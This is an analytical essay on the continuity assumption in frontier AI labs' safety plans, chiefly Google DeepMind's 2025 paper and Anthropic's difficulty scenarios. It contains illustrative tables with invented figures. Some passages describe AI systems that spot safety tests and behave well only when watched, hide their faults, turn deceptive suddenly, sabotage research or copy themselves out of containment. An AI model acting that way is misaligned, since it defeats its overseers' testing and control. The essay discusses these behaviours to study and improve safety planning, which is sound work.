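# Continuity assumptions in the safety plans of frontier AI labs

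## What a safety plan assumes and how to audit it

Frontier AI labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI all take seriously the prospect of AI that matches skilled people across most intellectual work, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), and accept that such systems could do severe harm. A safety plan is a lab's published account of how it intends to prevent that harm.

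In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe Google DeepMind's plan as a research roadmap with many problems still open. Anthropic explains its reasoning in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) and describes its research plans as short-term bets that it is ready to change. OpenAI presents *How we think about safety and alignment* as a snapshot of its current principles. Such documents are arguments about the future with few firm promises, so a reader can check them mainly by examining their premises.

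Safety plans depend most on continuity, the assumption that AI capability will not leap far ahead when the resources behind it grow gradually. If this holds, a lab can hope to test each system and fix its faults before building a much stronger one.

### Plans, frameworks and system cards

Labs publish two other kinds of safety document that matter to an audit. The first, a frontier safety framework, is a set of rules that links measured capabilities to required safeguards. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The lab names a threshold, such as the ability to help a novice make a known biological weapon, tests its models for that ability, and adds protections when a model reaches it. Under OpenAI's rules, a model at the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at "Critical"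 needs them during development too. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025. Nine of them had written conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development.

Safety frameworks are firmer than plans, partly because California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with one. They are also specific enough to grade. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades all twelve against 65 weighted criteria adapted from fields such as nuclear power and aviation. But a framework can still rest on an assumption of continuity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that frameworks differ in, among other things, the buffers between evaluations and thresholds. A buffer is a safety margin that has the lab act when a model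 comes near a threshold, before the model crosses it. The width it needs depends on how much more capable the next model might be.

A system card is the safety report that a lab issues with a particular model. It typically covers the model's capabilities, safety test results and safeguards at one point in time, and most of the evidence comes from the lab itself. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists its cards by model, with addenda for later variants. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) surveyed 100 model cards and found technical categories in more than 90% of them, while safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half. Outsiders cannot always repeat the tests. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes that some headline results depend on Anthropic's internal testing set-ups, and that similar practices are common across the industry.

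### The basic terms

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend, including in situations they did not test. Labs define misalignment differently. Shah and colleagues call a system misaligned only if it knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. They would call it a mistake if an AI agent burned out a power line because it did not know the line needed maintenance. OpenAI's definition covers any behaviour that is not in line with relevant human values, instructions, goals or intent, such as actions with unintended negative consequences. The same accident could therefore count as an alignment failure under OpenAI's definition but not under Shah and colleagues' definition.

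Anthropic organises its plan around a range of difficulty scenarios, which are suppositions about how hard it is to align very capable AI, from nearly solved to impossible.

The continuity assumption is that general capability will not jump when inputs rise gradually. Inputs are the resources used to make AI more capable, chiefly computation, data and research effort. A jump is a gain in capability far larger than expected from the increase in inputs. The assumption puts no limit on how fast the inputs themselves may rise.

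### Smooth in inputs, sudden in time

Suppose a lab scores general capability on a scale where every doubling of inputs adds ten points, so there are no jumps by construction. The first doubling takes human researchers twelve months. Then AI systems take over part of the research, and each further doubling takes half as long as the one before.

| Inputs (start = 1) | Month | Capability score | Gain over previous row | Months since previous row |
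|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50 | – | – |
| 2 | 12 | 60 | 10 | 12 |
| 4 | 18 | 70 | 10 | 6 |
| 8 | 21 | 80 | 10 | 3 |
| 16 | 22.5 | 90 | 10 | 1.5 |
| 32 | 23.25 | 100 | 10 | 0.75 |

Progress is even relative to inputs, at ten points per doubling, but it accelerates over time, with ten points in the first year and forty in the next eleven and a quarter months. A jump would be forty points from a single doubling. The safety implications depend on when the lab tests. If it tests at every doubling, each step is ten points, but the last interval is about three weeks long. If it tests once a year, the system at the second test is at least forty points above the system at the first, so the lab faces a large step because of its testing schedule, even though progress was smooth.

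The figures are invented, but Shah and colleagues think it plausible that automated research will accelerate itself in this way, which is why they state continuity relative to inputs and not to calendar time. They also cite a 2023 model by the researcher Tom Davidson. Its median estimate is that it will take three years to go from AI that can automate 20% of human cognitive labour to AI that can automate practically all of it. Over those three years, effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms, rises about ten-thousandfold. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but so steep that no one would want to ski down it.

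The older terms "slow" and "fast" takeoff blur this distinction. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* points out that smooth progress might well be faster than sudden progress, because AI would contribute to AI development throughout. In the sudden case, nobody applies AI seriously to that work until near the end. "Continuous" also has more than one meaning. *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* uses it to mean a path roughly in line with past progress, with no single project jumping ahead of all earlier ones. Anyone who extrapolated from the table's first year by calendar time would call the second year a break in the trend, even though the input-based assumption held throughout.

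### Why continuity is a bet on difficulty

The labs use continuity, which is a claim about capability, to support a claim about safety. This inference requires a further assumption about how hard alignment is.

All three labs favour some form of the iterative approach, in which a lab builds a system, tests and corrects it, and applies the lessons to the next one. Shah and colleagues infer from continuity that they can test their methods as they go, and that these methods need not yet withstand arbitrarily capable AI. Anthropic thinks safety methods may be extremely hard to plan in advance. Solving alignment one increment at a time works if a small increase in capability makes alignment only slightly harder, but it might make alignment much harder.

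A lab might build two systems ten points apart on the scale above, of which only the stronger can distinguish a safety test from ordinary use. The weaker system's faults show up in tests. If the stronger one behaves well whenever it detects a test, the lab's tests lose much of their value from one model to the next, even though capability has risen smoothly. Anthropic raised a similar possibility in 2023, when it wrote that some problems might appear only once systems understand their place in the world or can successfully deceive people.

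The value of continuity also depends on how hard alignment is. If present methods are nearly sufficient, they would probably still work after a sudden jump in capabilities. If alignment is impossible, gradual progress helps a lab only if it uses the warning to stop. Continuity matters most when alignment is hard but can be solved through repeated trial and correction. A lab that relies on continuity is assuming that alignment is no harder than that.

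The iterative approach keeps AI safe only if all four links in a chain of reasoning hold. The chain is reconstructed from reasoning common to the labs' documents, and no lab should be held responsible for its wording.

1. The next system is only moderately more capable than the last one the lab tested. Continuity supports this link without securing it, because the lab also decides how far to raise inputs between tests.
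2. There is time to test between steps. Shah and colleagues concede that accelerating research could leave very little calendar time in which to notice and react. Their answer is to have AI take on more of the safety work.
3. Faults in weaker systems resemble those in stronger ones. OpenAI calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future systems.
4. The lab notices if any of this fails, and stops. Noticing depends on measurement. Stopping depends on whether the lab will bear the cost, possibly while its competitors carry on.

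A rough calculation shows how much the plan depends on the fourth link. Suppose each of the first three links holds with probability 0.9 at any given step, independently of the others. All three then hold in 73% of steps (0.9³), and at least one fails in the other 27%. If the lab catches nine in ten of those failures and stops, 2.7% of steps end in an uncaught failure, and the chance of at least one uncaught failure over ten steps is about 24%. If it catches only half, that chance is about 77%.

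Nobody knows the real probabilities, and assuming the links are independent favors the plan. Fast acceleration leaves less time to test systems and notice problems. Concealment is worse, because a system that has learned to hide its faults breaks both the third and fourth links.

### Four situations, four kinds of plan

Capability may rise smoothly or suddenly, and alignment may be tractable (a lab could solve it with the effort and time it is likely to have) or intractable. Each combination calls for a different sort of plan.

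| | Alignment tractable | Alignment intractable |
|---|---|---|
| **Smooth capability** | Iterate: build, test, correct, release in steps and carry the lessons forward | Watch and stop: use the gradual rise to gather evidence that methods are failing, and halt at a point fixed beforehand |
| **Sudden capability** | Prepare ahead: develop safeguards before the capability exists, rehearse on weaker systems, keep wide margins | Abstain: do not take the step, and seek agreements that bind other developers, since weaker systems will give little warning |

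A lab in one of the two top-row cells will find it hard to tell which one it is in. Anthropic warns that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. A lab that iterates therefore needs to know in advance which observation would persuade it that it is in the right-hand cell. If it treats every successful fix as a sign that the problem is tractable, it has no such observation.

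Planning for the other cells also has drawbacks. Early research on future problems may produce safeguards that turn out to be infeasible or unnecessary, a difficulty that Shah and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. Abstaining means giving up the technology's benefits, and they doubt that restraint by some developers achieves much if an incautious one races ahead.

### The steps of the audit

Planners have had a method for this kind of examination since the early 1990s. Dewar, Builder and colleagues developed it at RAND, a research institute, for the United States Army, whose long-range planners had been extrapolating from trends, and described it in *Assumption-Based Planning* (1993). They define an assumption as an assertion about the future that underlies an organisation's plans, and consider it important if negating it would significantly change those plans. In his 2002 book of the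 same name, Dewar calls such assumptions "load-bearing" and looks for those that are also vulnerable to events.

For each of these assumptions, the planners define signposts, which are events that show the assumption is weakening; shaping actions, which help keep it true; and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure. At an AI lab, limiting how much inputs can increase from one model to the next would be a shaping action. Building strong containment before it is needed would be a hedging action.

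Planners can find it hard to notice the assumptions that matter most to their plans. Dewar recalls a manufacturer whose plans assumed the economy would keep booming. The head of planning seemed surprised when the RAND team pointed this out in late 2000, and the market turned before the company had fully considered a downturn. Most of the evidence for the method consists of anecdotes like this. Dewar and colleagues admit that nothing can prove in the short term that a planning method works, so they ask instead whether planners find it useful.

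RAND designed its procedure for use with an organisation's own planners. An outsider has to rely on what a lab publishes and does, so an audit of a safety plan runs somewhat differently:

1. State the assumption. Write it out with its yardstick (inputs or calendar time) and with the observation that would count against it. If the lab has left it implicit, infer it from the parts of the plan that would make no sense without it.
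2. Find what rests on it. Suppose the assumption false and see what would have to change. Test schedules and buffers are candidates, and so are deferred risks, which a lab leaves for later because the capability behind them is not yet in sight. Shah and colleagues defer the novel risks of superintelligence, for instance, and rely on continuity to give them warning.
3. Test each link, separately, against theory and evidence. A smooth curve of benchmark scores bears on the first link and is silent about the third.
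4. Read the fallback, which is what the lab has written that it will do if the assumption proves false. It may be in the framework and not in the plan. A usable fallback has a trigger that someone can observe and an action that follows from it.
5. Compare it with conduct. Set what the lab wrote beside what it did when a link came under strain.

The last step requires the version in force at the time, because labs revise these texts often. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's as current in December 2025. *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* lists version 3.3 for Anthropic, effective 26 May 2026, and version 3.1 for Google DeepMind, effective 17 April 2026. Using the December texts to judge either lab's behaviour in the summer of 2026 would mean applying rules the lab had already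 replaced.

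## Stating the assumption exactly: Google DeepMind's 2025 paper

Google DeepMind's plan is the easiest of the three to begin with because the company wrote down its assumptions and argued for each one. It published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* in April 2025, calling it "a starting point for vital conversations" (Google DeepMind, 2025). The paper devotes nearly twenty pages to defending five assumptions about how AI will develop. Samuel Albanie, a co-author who worked mostly on those pages, discussed them with the podcaster Daniel Filan (2025) in *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*. He said that some of the assumptions had been implicit in the team's research, and that writing them out made him ask when the team would have to abandon them.

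The plan is meant for what Shah and colleagues call Exceptional AGI, a system that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Albanie explained that "skilled" limits the comparison to people who have the skill. A system's juggling, for example, would have to beat 99% of jugglers, since anyone who learns to juggle is already better at it than most people.

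### The five assumptions

1. **Current paradigm continuation:** developers will go on building frontier AI in broadly the present way for the foreseeable future.
2. **No human ceiling:** AI capability will not stop rising once it equals that of the most capable people.
3. **Uncertain timelines:** nobody knows when very capable AI will arrive, and it could plausibly come by 2030.
4. **Potential for accelerating improvement:** AI that automates research could speed up the making of better AI, in a feedback loop.
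5. **Approximate continuity:** general capability will not make large jumps while inputs rise continuously.

The paper's summary lists only four of these assumptions. It omits the first, which makes the fifth, continuity, harder to audit because it depends on the first. Shah and colleagues accept that a large enough change of paradigm could bring new research problems and a different rate of progress, which would put continuity in doubt. They answer that they would have to reconsider the whole approach in that case anyway.

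"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" defines the current paradigm by three ideas: increasing computation and data, using learning and search to turn them into capability, and improving algorithms. The definition is loose. Albanie told Filan that a lab could abandon the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and stay within the paradigm. Evolutionary search would also fit, but running copies of human brains on computers would not. Filan pointed out that a more specific assumption is harder to believe but justifies more research.

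Because the paradigm is defined loosely, the continuity assumption also has to cover more cases. A radically new training method could fall inside the paradigm and still perform far better than existing ones. Shah and colleagues think such a discontinuous improvement is unlikely, though they do not rule it out. If it happened, they could not attribute it to a change of paradigm.

### What continuity rules out

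Approximate continuity is the assumption that general AI capabilities will scale "fairly smoothly and predictably" with computation, research effort and data, with no large jumps relative to those inputs. The plan needs progress to be predictable as well as smooth, because the lab will use forecasts to decide which safeguards to build, and a smooth curve can still bend upwards at a point that nobody forecast.

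A little notation makes the limits of the claim clearer. Let *x* stand for the combined inputs and *C* for general capability, with *C* = *f*(*x*). The speed of progress in calendar time is then

d*C*/d*t* = *f*′(*x*) · d*x*/d*t*

Here *f*′(*x*) is the capability gained per unit of input, and d*x*/d*t* is how fast the inputs grow. Continuity restricts only *f*′(*x*), so the lab in the earlier table of doublings could gain forty points in under a year without a jump.

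In a footnote, Shah and colleagues count sufficiently drastic acceleration relative to inputs as a jump, so a lab can't defend the assumption by pointing out that a near-vertical curve has no break in it. Their example of a jump is an extreme one, a single step from the chatbots of 2025 to a system that makes all human economic activity obsolete. They think a lab that took such a step would very likely have failed to foresee some major problem.

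A lab can count processors and words of training data, but the research effort contributed by its AI systems is a much harder input to measure. If a new model scored far above forecast, the lab could conclude that its AI systems must have contributed more research than it had thought, and that capability was therefore on trend. If a lab were free to reason like this, no result could count against continuity. Albanie acknowledged to Filan that the approach relies on very careful measurement of how good the models are at research.

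To be audited, the assumption needs to include a forecast. Before training, the lab would record the planned increases in computation and data, estimate the research effort by people and by AI, and predict the new model's scores on a broad set of tasks. Scores far above the prediction on most of those tasks would count against continuity. The lab could not defend the assumption by revising its estimate of research effort afterwards unless it had independent evidence for the revision.

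### Which surprises the plan tolerates

Shah and colleagues do not require perfect prediction. They accept sudden improvements that stay within three limits:

- **Not too large.** The model does not go from completely incapable of a task to reliably capable of it in one jump.
- **Not too frequent.** Surprises are rare enough for the lab to deal with each at reasonable expense.
- **Not too general.** The improvement is confined to a narrow capability and does not happen across the board.

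The first limit depends on reliability because most of the harms the paper addresses require complex plans. If a model succeeds at each step of a plan 70% of the time, and the steps are independent, it completes an eight-step plan in about 6% of attempts. At 95% per step, it completes the plan in about 66% of attempts.

The third limit depends on bottlenecks. If only one ability improves, the others should still prevent the model from doing much in the real world.

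In two invented cases, a lab tests each model on 20 kinds of task, and its last model succeeded 20% of the time on each. The lab triples the training computation for its next model and forecasts 24% on each. In the narrow case, the new model reaches 85% at finding flaws in software and 24% on everything else. In the broad case, it reaches 60% on all 20. The table also shows the chance of completing a cyberattack that needs three of these abilities, assuming the abilities are independent.

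| | Last model | Forecast | Narrow jump | Broad jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding software flaws | 20% | 24% | 85% | 60% |
| Avoiding detection | 20% | 24% | 24% | 60% |
| Spreading through a network | 20% | 24% | 24% | 60% |
| Average over all 20 kinds of task | 20% | 24% | 27% | 60% |
| Whole attack | 0.8% | 1.4% | 4.9% | 21.6% |

The narrow jump is larger on its own task, at 65 points against 40, but the broad jump makes the whole attack more than four times as likely to succeed. The broad jump stays within the first limit because the model has not become reliable at anything, so it counts as a problem only under the third limit. The narrow jump is probably tolerable under all three limits, although 85% is close to the 90% that Shah and colleagues use elsewhere in the paper as the mark of a dramatic gain.

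Either jump could break the second limit, depending on how many other surprises the safety team has to handle. A team that needs three months to deal with a surprise can manage one a year. But if the lab trains six models a year and each brings a surprise, the team has eighteen months of work every twelve months.

The bottleneck argument is weaker for misuse than for an AI system acting alone. A criminal group that can already avoid detection and spread through networks needs help only with the first task, so the narrow jump raises its success rate from 20% to 85%. A lab that watches broad scores might also mistake the narrow jump for noise, because it lifts the average only three points above forecast.

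Shah and colleagues say that emergency efforts can deal with some surprises after they happen but are too expensive to be a general strategy. They think adequate protection would be economically infeasible if progress were completely unpredictable.

### What rests on the assumption

If continuity proved false, testing in steps would be the first part of the plan to fail, and that is how Shah and colleagues expect to find their mistaken beliefs. They also want to build defences before they are needed. If forecasts suggest that models will soon be better at hacking, the lab can improve its detection of misuse in time, and it can strengthen the isolated environments in which it runs models before any model can copy itself out of them.

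Shah and colleagues write that continuity makes it acceptable for a lab to extrapolate trends instead of preparing for arbitrarily powerful capabilities at any moment, though the lab still needs foresight. Extrapolation requires an accurate picture of what present models can do. They value iterative deployment for helping to provide this, because users are likely to discover abilities that the company missed. But if someone outside the lab finds a technique that greatly improves models already on the market, the public gains capabilities that no safety test has covered, which Shah and colleagues call potentially destabilising.

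Google DeepMind's testing schedule also depends on continuity. In an interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, Shah argued that tests for dangerous capabilities need not come before every release, because if a model was below the threshold a month ago and the threshold leaves a reasonable buffer before danger, the next model will not have crossed that buffer. He said that the company's Frontier Safety Framework had worked this way since its first version. On the earlier scale of ten points per doubling, a buffer of 20 points equals two doublings. A single jump of 40 points would take a model from below the threshold to well past the danger level, and the lab would have released it based on an old test.

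The continuity assumption also determines how far ahead the lab has to plan. Shah and colleagues prepare for capabilities that could plausibly arise over "the next several scales" and leave stronger ones for later. They propose research and safeguards now for some risks and defer others until there is more evidence. They leave some risks out of the paper altogether, for different reasons.

| Treatment | Risks | Reason |
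|---|---|---|
| Address now | Misuse; misalignment in chatbots, reasoning models and agents; AI concepts that unaided people do not easily understand; sabotage by AI systems doing the kinds of research people do | The capabilities exist or are foreseeable |
| Defer | Goal drift; AI systems that edit their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model); novel risks from superintelligence | The capabilities are not yet in sight |
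| Leave out | Mistakes; structural risks, such as people gradually losing influence to AI | Ordinary safety engineering should handle mistakes; structural risks need their own remedies, often new norms or institutions |

Shah and colleagues rely on continuity for warning only about the risks they defer, such as goal drift. In goal drift, a system learns so much while in use that its concepts change and its goals change with them, which could undo whatever safety its training had given it. Shah and colleagues distinguish this from goal misgeneralisation, which they do try to address, and in which a system turns out to pursue a different goal when it meets unfamiliar situations. They defer goal drift because they judged current models' learning abilities too weak to cause it.

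Shah and colleagues defer these risks, expecting to foresee them in time as long as safety research accelerates in parallel with capabilities. Foreseeing them also requires someone to watch for the right signs. For goal drift, they recommend monitoring how well AI systems learn to learn. They recommend nothing so specific for superintelligence, because they do not yet know which new capabilities it would bring. Gradual progress might well produce early signs of those capabilities, but a lab would have to recognise them without a description of what to look for.

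Shah and colleagues explicitly link continuity to this choice of scope in their passage on limitations, writing that approximate continuity "justifies this decision" to concentrate on the foreseeable future. They reason that capabilities do not typically jump by large amounts, so "we should not expect such risks to catch us by surprise". A claim about what typically happens is good enough for planning a product, but here a single exception could be enough to cause severe harm. They grant that it would be stronger still to cover future developments exhaustively, including the possibility that AI scientists invent technologies that favour attackers over defenders.

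### Why the plan favours "anytime" methods

Shah and colleagues call a safety approach "anytime" if a lab could adopt it at short notice. In practice, such approaches fit the way labs already train and run models. One is amplified oversight, where AI systems help people judge work that is too hard to judge unaided. For example, two copies of a model might point out flaws in each other's answers to a human judge. Another is robust training, which exposes a model to a wider range of situations, especially ones where it fails. A third is monitoring, where a checker that takes little compute passes suspicious outputs to a more capable one.

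These empirical methods are preferable mostly because they are available sooner, though they are rougher. Some other approaches might offer stronger theoretical guarantees, but they may not be ready if Exceptional AGI arrives this decade. The paradigm assumption supports the same choice, since methods designed for present training are useful only while training stays similar.

Continuity is also a reason to favor rough methods over theoretical guarantees. If capability rises in moderate steps, a lab can use a rough method for the next few steps and replace it when it starts to fail. A guarantee that held at every level of capability would be most valuable to a lab that might meet a vastly stronger system without warning. A reader who rejects continuity therefore has reason to put more money into theory, even if they agree that time is short.

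Shah and colleagues think it is worth investing in slower work on agent foundations (the theory of how goal-directed systems reason and choose), the science of deep learning, and formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check a system. They think this work could succeed over a longer period and provide more safety, but they do not recommend it as a frontier developer's main approach. Albanie told Filan that the team pursues a range of approaches because timelines are uncertain, although some of the options would make little sense if progress accelerated sharply.

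Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Google's Safety Plan*, calls the near-term focus a larger concern. He does not expect Google to do everything, but he thinks it would be a major mistake if everyone gave up on long-term work, and he doubts that universities will fill the gap. He also points out that foreseeing a risk does not make it safe to delay studying it. If early signs of a capability appear three years before it becomes dangerous, and the safeguard takes eight years to develop, a lab that waits for those signs will be five years late, even if continuity holds throughout. Deferring a risk is safe only if the warning comes early enough to complete the research, and Google DeepMind's paper does not estimate the warning time or the research time for the risks it defers.

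### Objections and replies

Mowshowitz accepts the first four assumptions, with some reservations about the first, and praises the paper for setting them out. He calls the fifth "scary as all hell". He gives weight to the historical arguments against jumps but is not confident in them. He regards the steps between GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as relatively discontinuous, at least from the outside. But Shah and colleagues cite estimates that training computation rose about tenfold from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, so a large gain there need not be a jump relative to inputs. The gain would still have surprised people outside the lab, and Mowshowitz expects some progress to be technically continuous without feeling that way.

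His complaint about vagueness is harder to answer. He asks what would be too large, too frequent or too general, and how heavily the plan relies on the answer. The three limits contain no numbers. The paper gives one in its discussion of evidence, a rise from chance to above 90% on a single task, but the broad jump in the table is much more dangerous and never comes near that figure. Without a number for generality, two readers could disagree about whether the same results showed that continuity had failed.

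Mowshowitz thinks it is reasonable to plan mostly for continuous progress if the lab also has a plan for a sudden jump. The lab would have to decide in advance who can raise the alarm and what happens next, because there would be little time and strong pressure to continue.

He also objects that smooth progress in capability may not bring smooth changes in behaviour. Once a model becomes just capable enough for a new strategy to pay off, it may start behaving quite differently. Shah has since conceded something close to this. He told Wiblin that an unexpectedly capable model seems pretty unlikely, but that a model's tendency to do harm could change significantly from one version to the next, since small changes late in training can have big effects. So he thinks a lab needs to test before release if its safety case depends on the model's good behaviour. An old test plus a buffer may therefore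 be enough for dangerous abilities, but not for alignment.

Filan also asked how a lab could find time to run experiments, interpret the results and fix the problems they revealed if research effort, and capability with it, were growing very fast. Albanie replied that the lab would keep projecting its safety buffers forward and reassess the risk at shorter and shorter intervals. He said "the system would have to stop" if continuing became unsafe.

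Filan tried the idea out with numbers. Suppose the lab knows that its safeguards will work for the next doubling of research effort, and it has new ones ready when effort has grown by a factor of 1.3. At a steady growth rate, reaching that point takes about 38% of the doubling time. If effort doubles every twelve months, the lab has the new safeguards ready about seven and a half months before the doubling ends. If effort doubles every three weeks, it has them ready only 13 days before the end, and has had eight days to design them. Filan suggested that AI systems would have to do much of this work, and Albanie agreed that in a fast-moving period this is "a fairly foundational component".

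That is a bigger commitment than the paper suggests, since Shah and colleagues write that their approach is not primarily aimed at building AI that can do safety research. Albanie explained that the team currently has a varied portfolio, which would concentrate on automated safety research if development sped up. He thought it highly plausible that progress would then stall because nobody could make a strong safety case for continuing. But he also said that stopping would result from finding no adequate safeguard, and is not a founding principle of the plan.

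Online commenters on the paper's abstract worried less about the quality of the plan than about whether the company would act on it. One argued that leaders' reluctance to accept moderate costs held back safety at Google DeepMind more than the quality of its plan did. Another asked whether the company would commit to halting research if it could not make a robust safety case, and whether the safety team could veto a release. A third thought that a moderate safety budget could achieve a lot without either commitment. Shah later answered the veto question when Wiblin passed it on from a listener. He said that his team's role is advisory and that Google's chief executive can overrule it. He also objected to the premise that a safety team and its company are adversaries. Still, his answer means that if the safety team notices a jump, someone else decides whether to stop because of it.

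The commenters also argued about bootstrapping, in which each aligned model helps to align its successor. A sceptic expected every new model to be at most as well aligned as the one before, and probably less so. A defender of the plan replied that alignment could also improve, because a stronger model might be better at finding the situations in which it would misbehave, and developers could then train the next model on those. Neither had evidence from systems as capable as those the plan is for. Continuity limits how much stronger the next model will be, but it does not determine whether small alignment errors shrink or accumulate from one model to the next.

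### The assumption after 2025

Shah and colleagues describe their approach as exploratory and expect it to change. Albanie considered it highly likely that the team would make a new plan within the paper's five-year horizon. Google DeepMind has meanwhile revised the Frontier Safety Framework, through which it carries out its misuse strategy.

When Shah spoke to Wiblin, no later than February 2026, he still expected AI capability to rise smoothly with computation and labour, even during an intelligence explosion in which it rose very fast in calendar time. He thought the record of AI development by then was enough to support this view. He said he was giving his own opinions, not Google DeepMind's.

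## Reading a plan by difficulty: Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety*, from March 2023, starts from uncertainty about how hard alignment will be, whereas Google DeepMind's plan starts from assumptions about how AI capability will grow. Anthropic did not commit to one level of difficulty and tried to choose research that would be useful at several. An auditor therefore has to work out which level the plan mostly prepares for, and whether Anthropic would notice if the actual level were different.

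### The scenarios and the grades between them

Anthropic divides its range of difficulty into three scenarios.

In the optimistic scenario, the methods available in 2023 are already close to sufficient. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Another is Constitutional AI, where a model corrects its own answers using written principles. Catastrophic safety failures are very unlikely, so the main risks are more familiar ones, such as misuse, widespread automation and shifts in power between countries.

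In the intermediate scenario, a catastrophe is possible or even plausible, but enough scientific and engineering work can prevent it. In what Anthropic calls "medium-easy" cases, researchers can make a lot of progress by refining methods like Constitutional AI. In "medium-hard" cases, the best hope seems to be mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a neural network into algorithms that people can understand.

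In the pessimistic scenario, people cannot control or give values to a system broadly more intelligent than they are, so nobody should build one. Anthropic also mentions a "near-pessimistic" scenario, in which the world might halt AI progress while it concentrates on safety research.

The boundary between medium-hard and near-pessimistic scenarios depends partly on time, since a safeguard helps only if researchers finish it before dangerous systems arrive. A lab that speeds up AI development can therefore put itself in a worse scenario even though the technical problem is the same.

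### Where each line of research pays off

Anthropic lists six research directions. Sorting them by scenario shows what the plan would contribute in each.

| Research direction | What researchers do | Where it matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Societal impacts | Measure bias, misuse and economic effects | Optimistic |
| Scalable oversight | Use AI systems to help people supervise AI | Intermediate |
| Process-oriented learning | Reward a system for following steps that people understand and approve, not for its results | Intermediate |
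| Mechanistic interpretability | Look inside a model for the causes of its behaviour | Medium-hard, and pessimistic as a source of warning |
| Understanding generalisation | Trace a model's outputs back to its training data | Medium-hard and pessimistic |
| Testing for dangerous failure modes | Train harmful traits into small models on purpose and study them | Intermediate and pessimistic |

Anthropic's post assigns only some of these to a scenario. Christopher Olah, an Anthropic co-founder who leads its interpretability research, placed others when he answered a reader's questions in a 2023 forum thread about the post. He described scalable oversight and process-oriented learning as attempts to move from optimistic scenarios towards intermediate ones, and said that Anthropic had aimed its interpretability work at gaps in the portfolio for pessimistic scenarios. The optimistic row includes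 societal impacts by inference, because that work addresses the risks that remain in optimistic scenarios.

Anthropic also separates research that makes models safer, which it calls alignment capabilities, from research that finds out how safe they are, which it calls alignment science. If alignment is tractable, Anthropic expects alignment capabilities to matter most. The harder alignment is, the more it expects to depend on alignment science to find flaws in its methods. If alignment is nearly impossible, alignment science would let Anthropic make a convincing case for halting development, using failed safety methods as evidence.

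### Where the bet lies

Anthropic calls this a "portfolio approach" and contrasts it with betting on a single scenario. But it writes that safety research is likely to have an outsized impact in intermediate scenarios, where it hopes to improve matters significantly. Things would probably go well anyway in the optimistic scenario, while in the pessimistic one no safety technique would work and Anthropic's job would be to sound the alarm.

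The plan is therefore mostly a bet on intermediate difficulty. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) similarly thinks that Anthropic is great if the problems are difficult but solvable with its approaches, and that things look grim for everyone if the problems are well beyond what those approaches can solve.

Anthropic can divide its research the way an investor divides money among many shares to limit losses, but it can't divide the decision to train a more capable model. If that decision is good in one scenario and terrible in another, a varied research programme does not remove the risk.

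The table uses invented figures to illustrate how much this could matter. It gives the chance of avoiding catastrophe in each scenario, with and without Anthropic's work at the frontier, and treats the three scenarios as equally likely. In the pessimistic scenario, the world can avoid catastrophe only by stopping in time. Anthropic's work might make that more likely by providing a warning, or less likely by intensifying the race.

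| | Without the frontier work | With it, if the warning succeeds | With it, if the race intensifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 95% | 97% | 97% |
| Intermediate | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Pessimistic | 30% | 40% | 5% |
| Average | 55% | 66% | 54% |

In both cases, the research produces the same large gain in the intermediate scenario. But whether the plan helps overall depends on what happens in the pessimistic scenario, where Anthropic expects its safety techniques to help least.

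Olah acknowledged that Anthropic's research was, at the time, in some ways more invested in optimistic scenarios. He thought large gains were available in relatively easy worlds, and that researchers learn a lot by trying the simplest methods first, starting with prompting and then fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples). He also pointed out that many pessimistic scenarios involve easy methods that seem to work and then fail, and that researchers need to have those methods to study such scenarios. He expected the number of projects aimed at pessimistic scenarios to grow.

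A commenter in the forum discussion of Anthropic's post argued that scaling up quickly is fine if alignment is nearly automatic but very risky if deception appears abruptly, and that the portfolio language hides this conflict. Spreading belief evenly over the scenarios could also make the plan too easy to defend, because its supporters can answer any objection by pointing to a different scenario.

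### How far iteration depends on continuity

Anthropic thinks safety research needs close contact with real models, especially large ones, partly because large models differ qualitatively from small ones, "including sudden, unpredictable changes". Yet it also calls improvements in AI performance predictable, because its founders had found scaling laws, which are regular relationships between a model's performance and the computation and data used to train it.

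These views are compatible if average performance rises smoothly while particular abilities appear suddenly. Shah and colleagues also accept narrow surprises of this kind. But a sudden ability to deceive could defeat Anthropic's method, since broad capability scores might show nothing unusual.

Iteration does not need continuity as a research method. If large models never did anything surprising, Anthropic could study small ones and would have less reason to work at the frontier. But relying on iteration to stay safe while building large models does require something like continuity, because researchers must be able to detect dangerous traits before a model can use them to do irreparable harm. This requirement could fail even if general capability rose smoothly, and it could still be met if a model's abilities jumped in some harmless area.

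The same forum commenter objected that a lab that expects to be surprised by its next model should not be building it yet. The commenter wanted labs to stop scaling until they had worked out how abilities emerged between GPT-3 and GPT-4, two successive OpenAI models. Anthropic had anticipated some of this. It described a balancing act in which safety-motivated research must not accelerate dangerous deployments, but excessive caution would leave the most careful researchers working on systems far behind the frontier.

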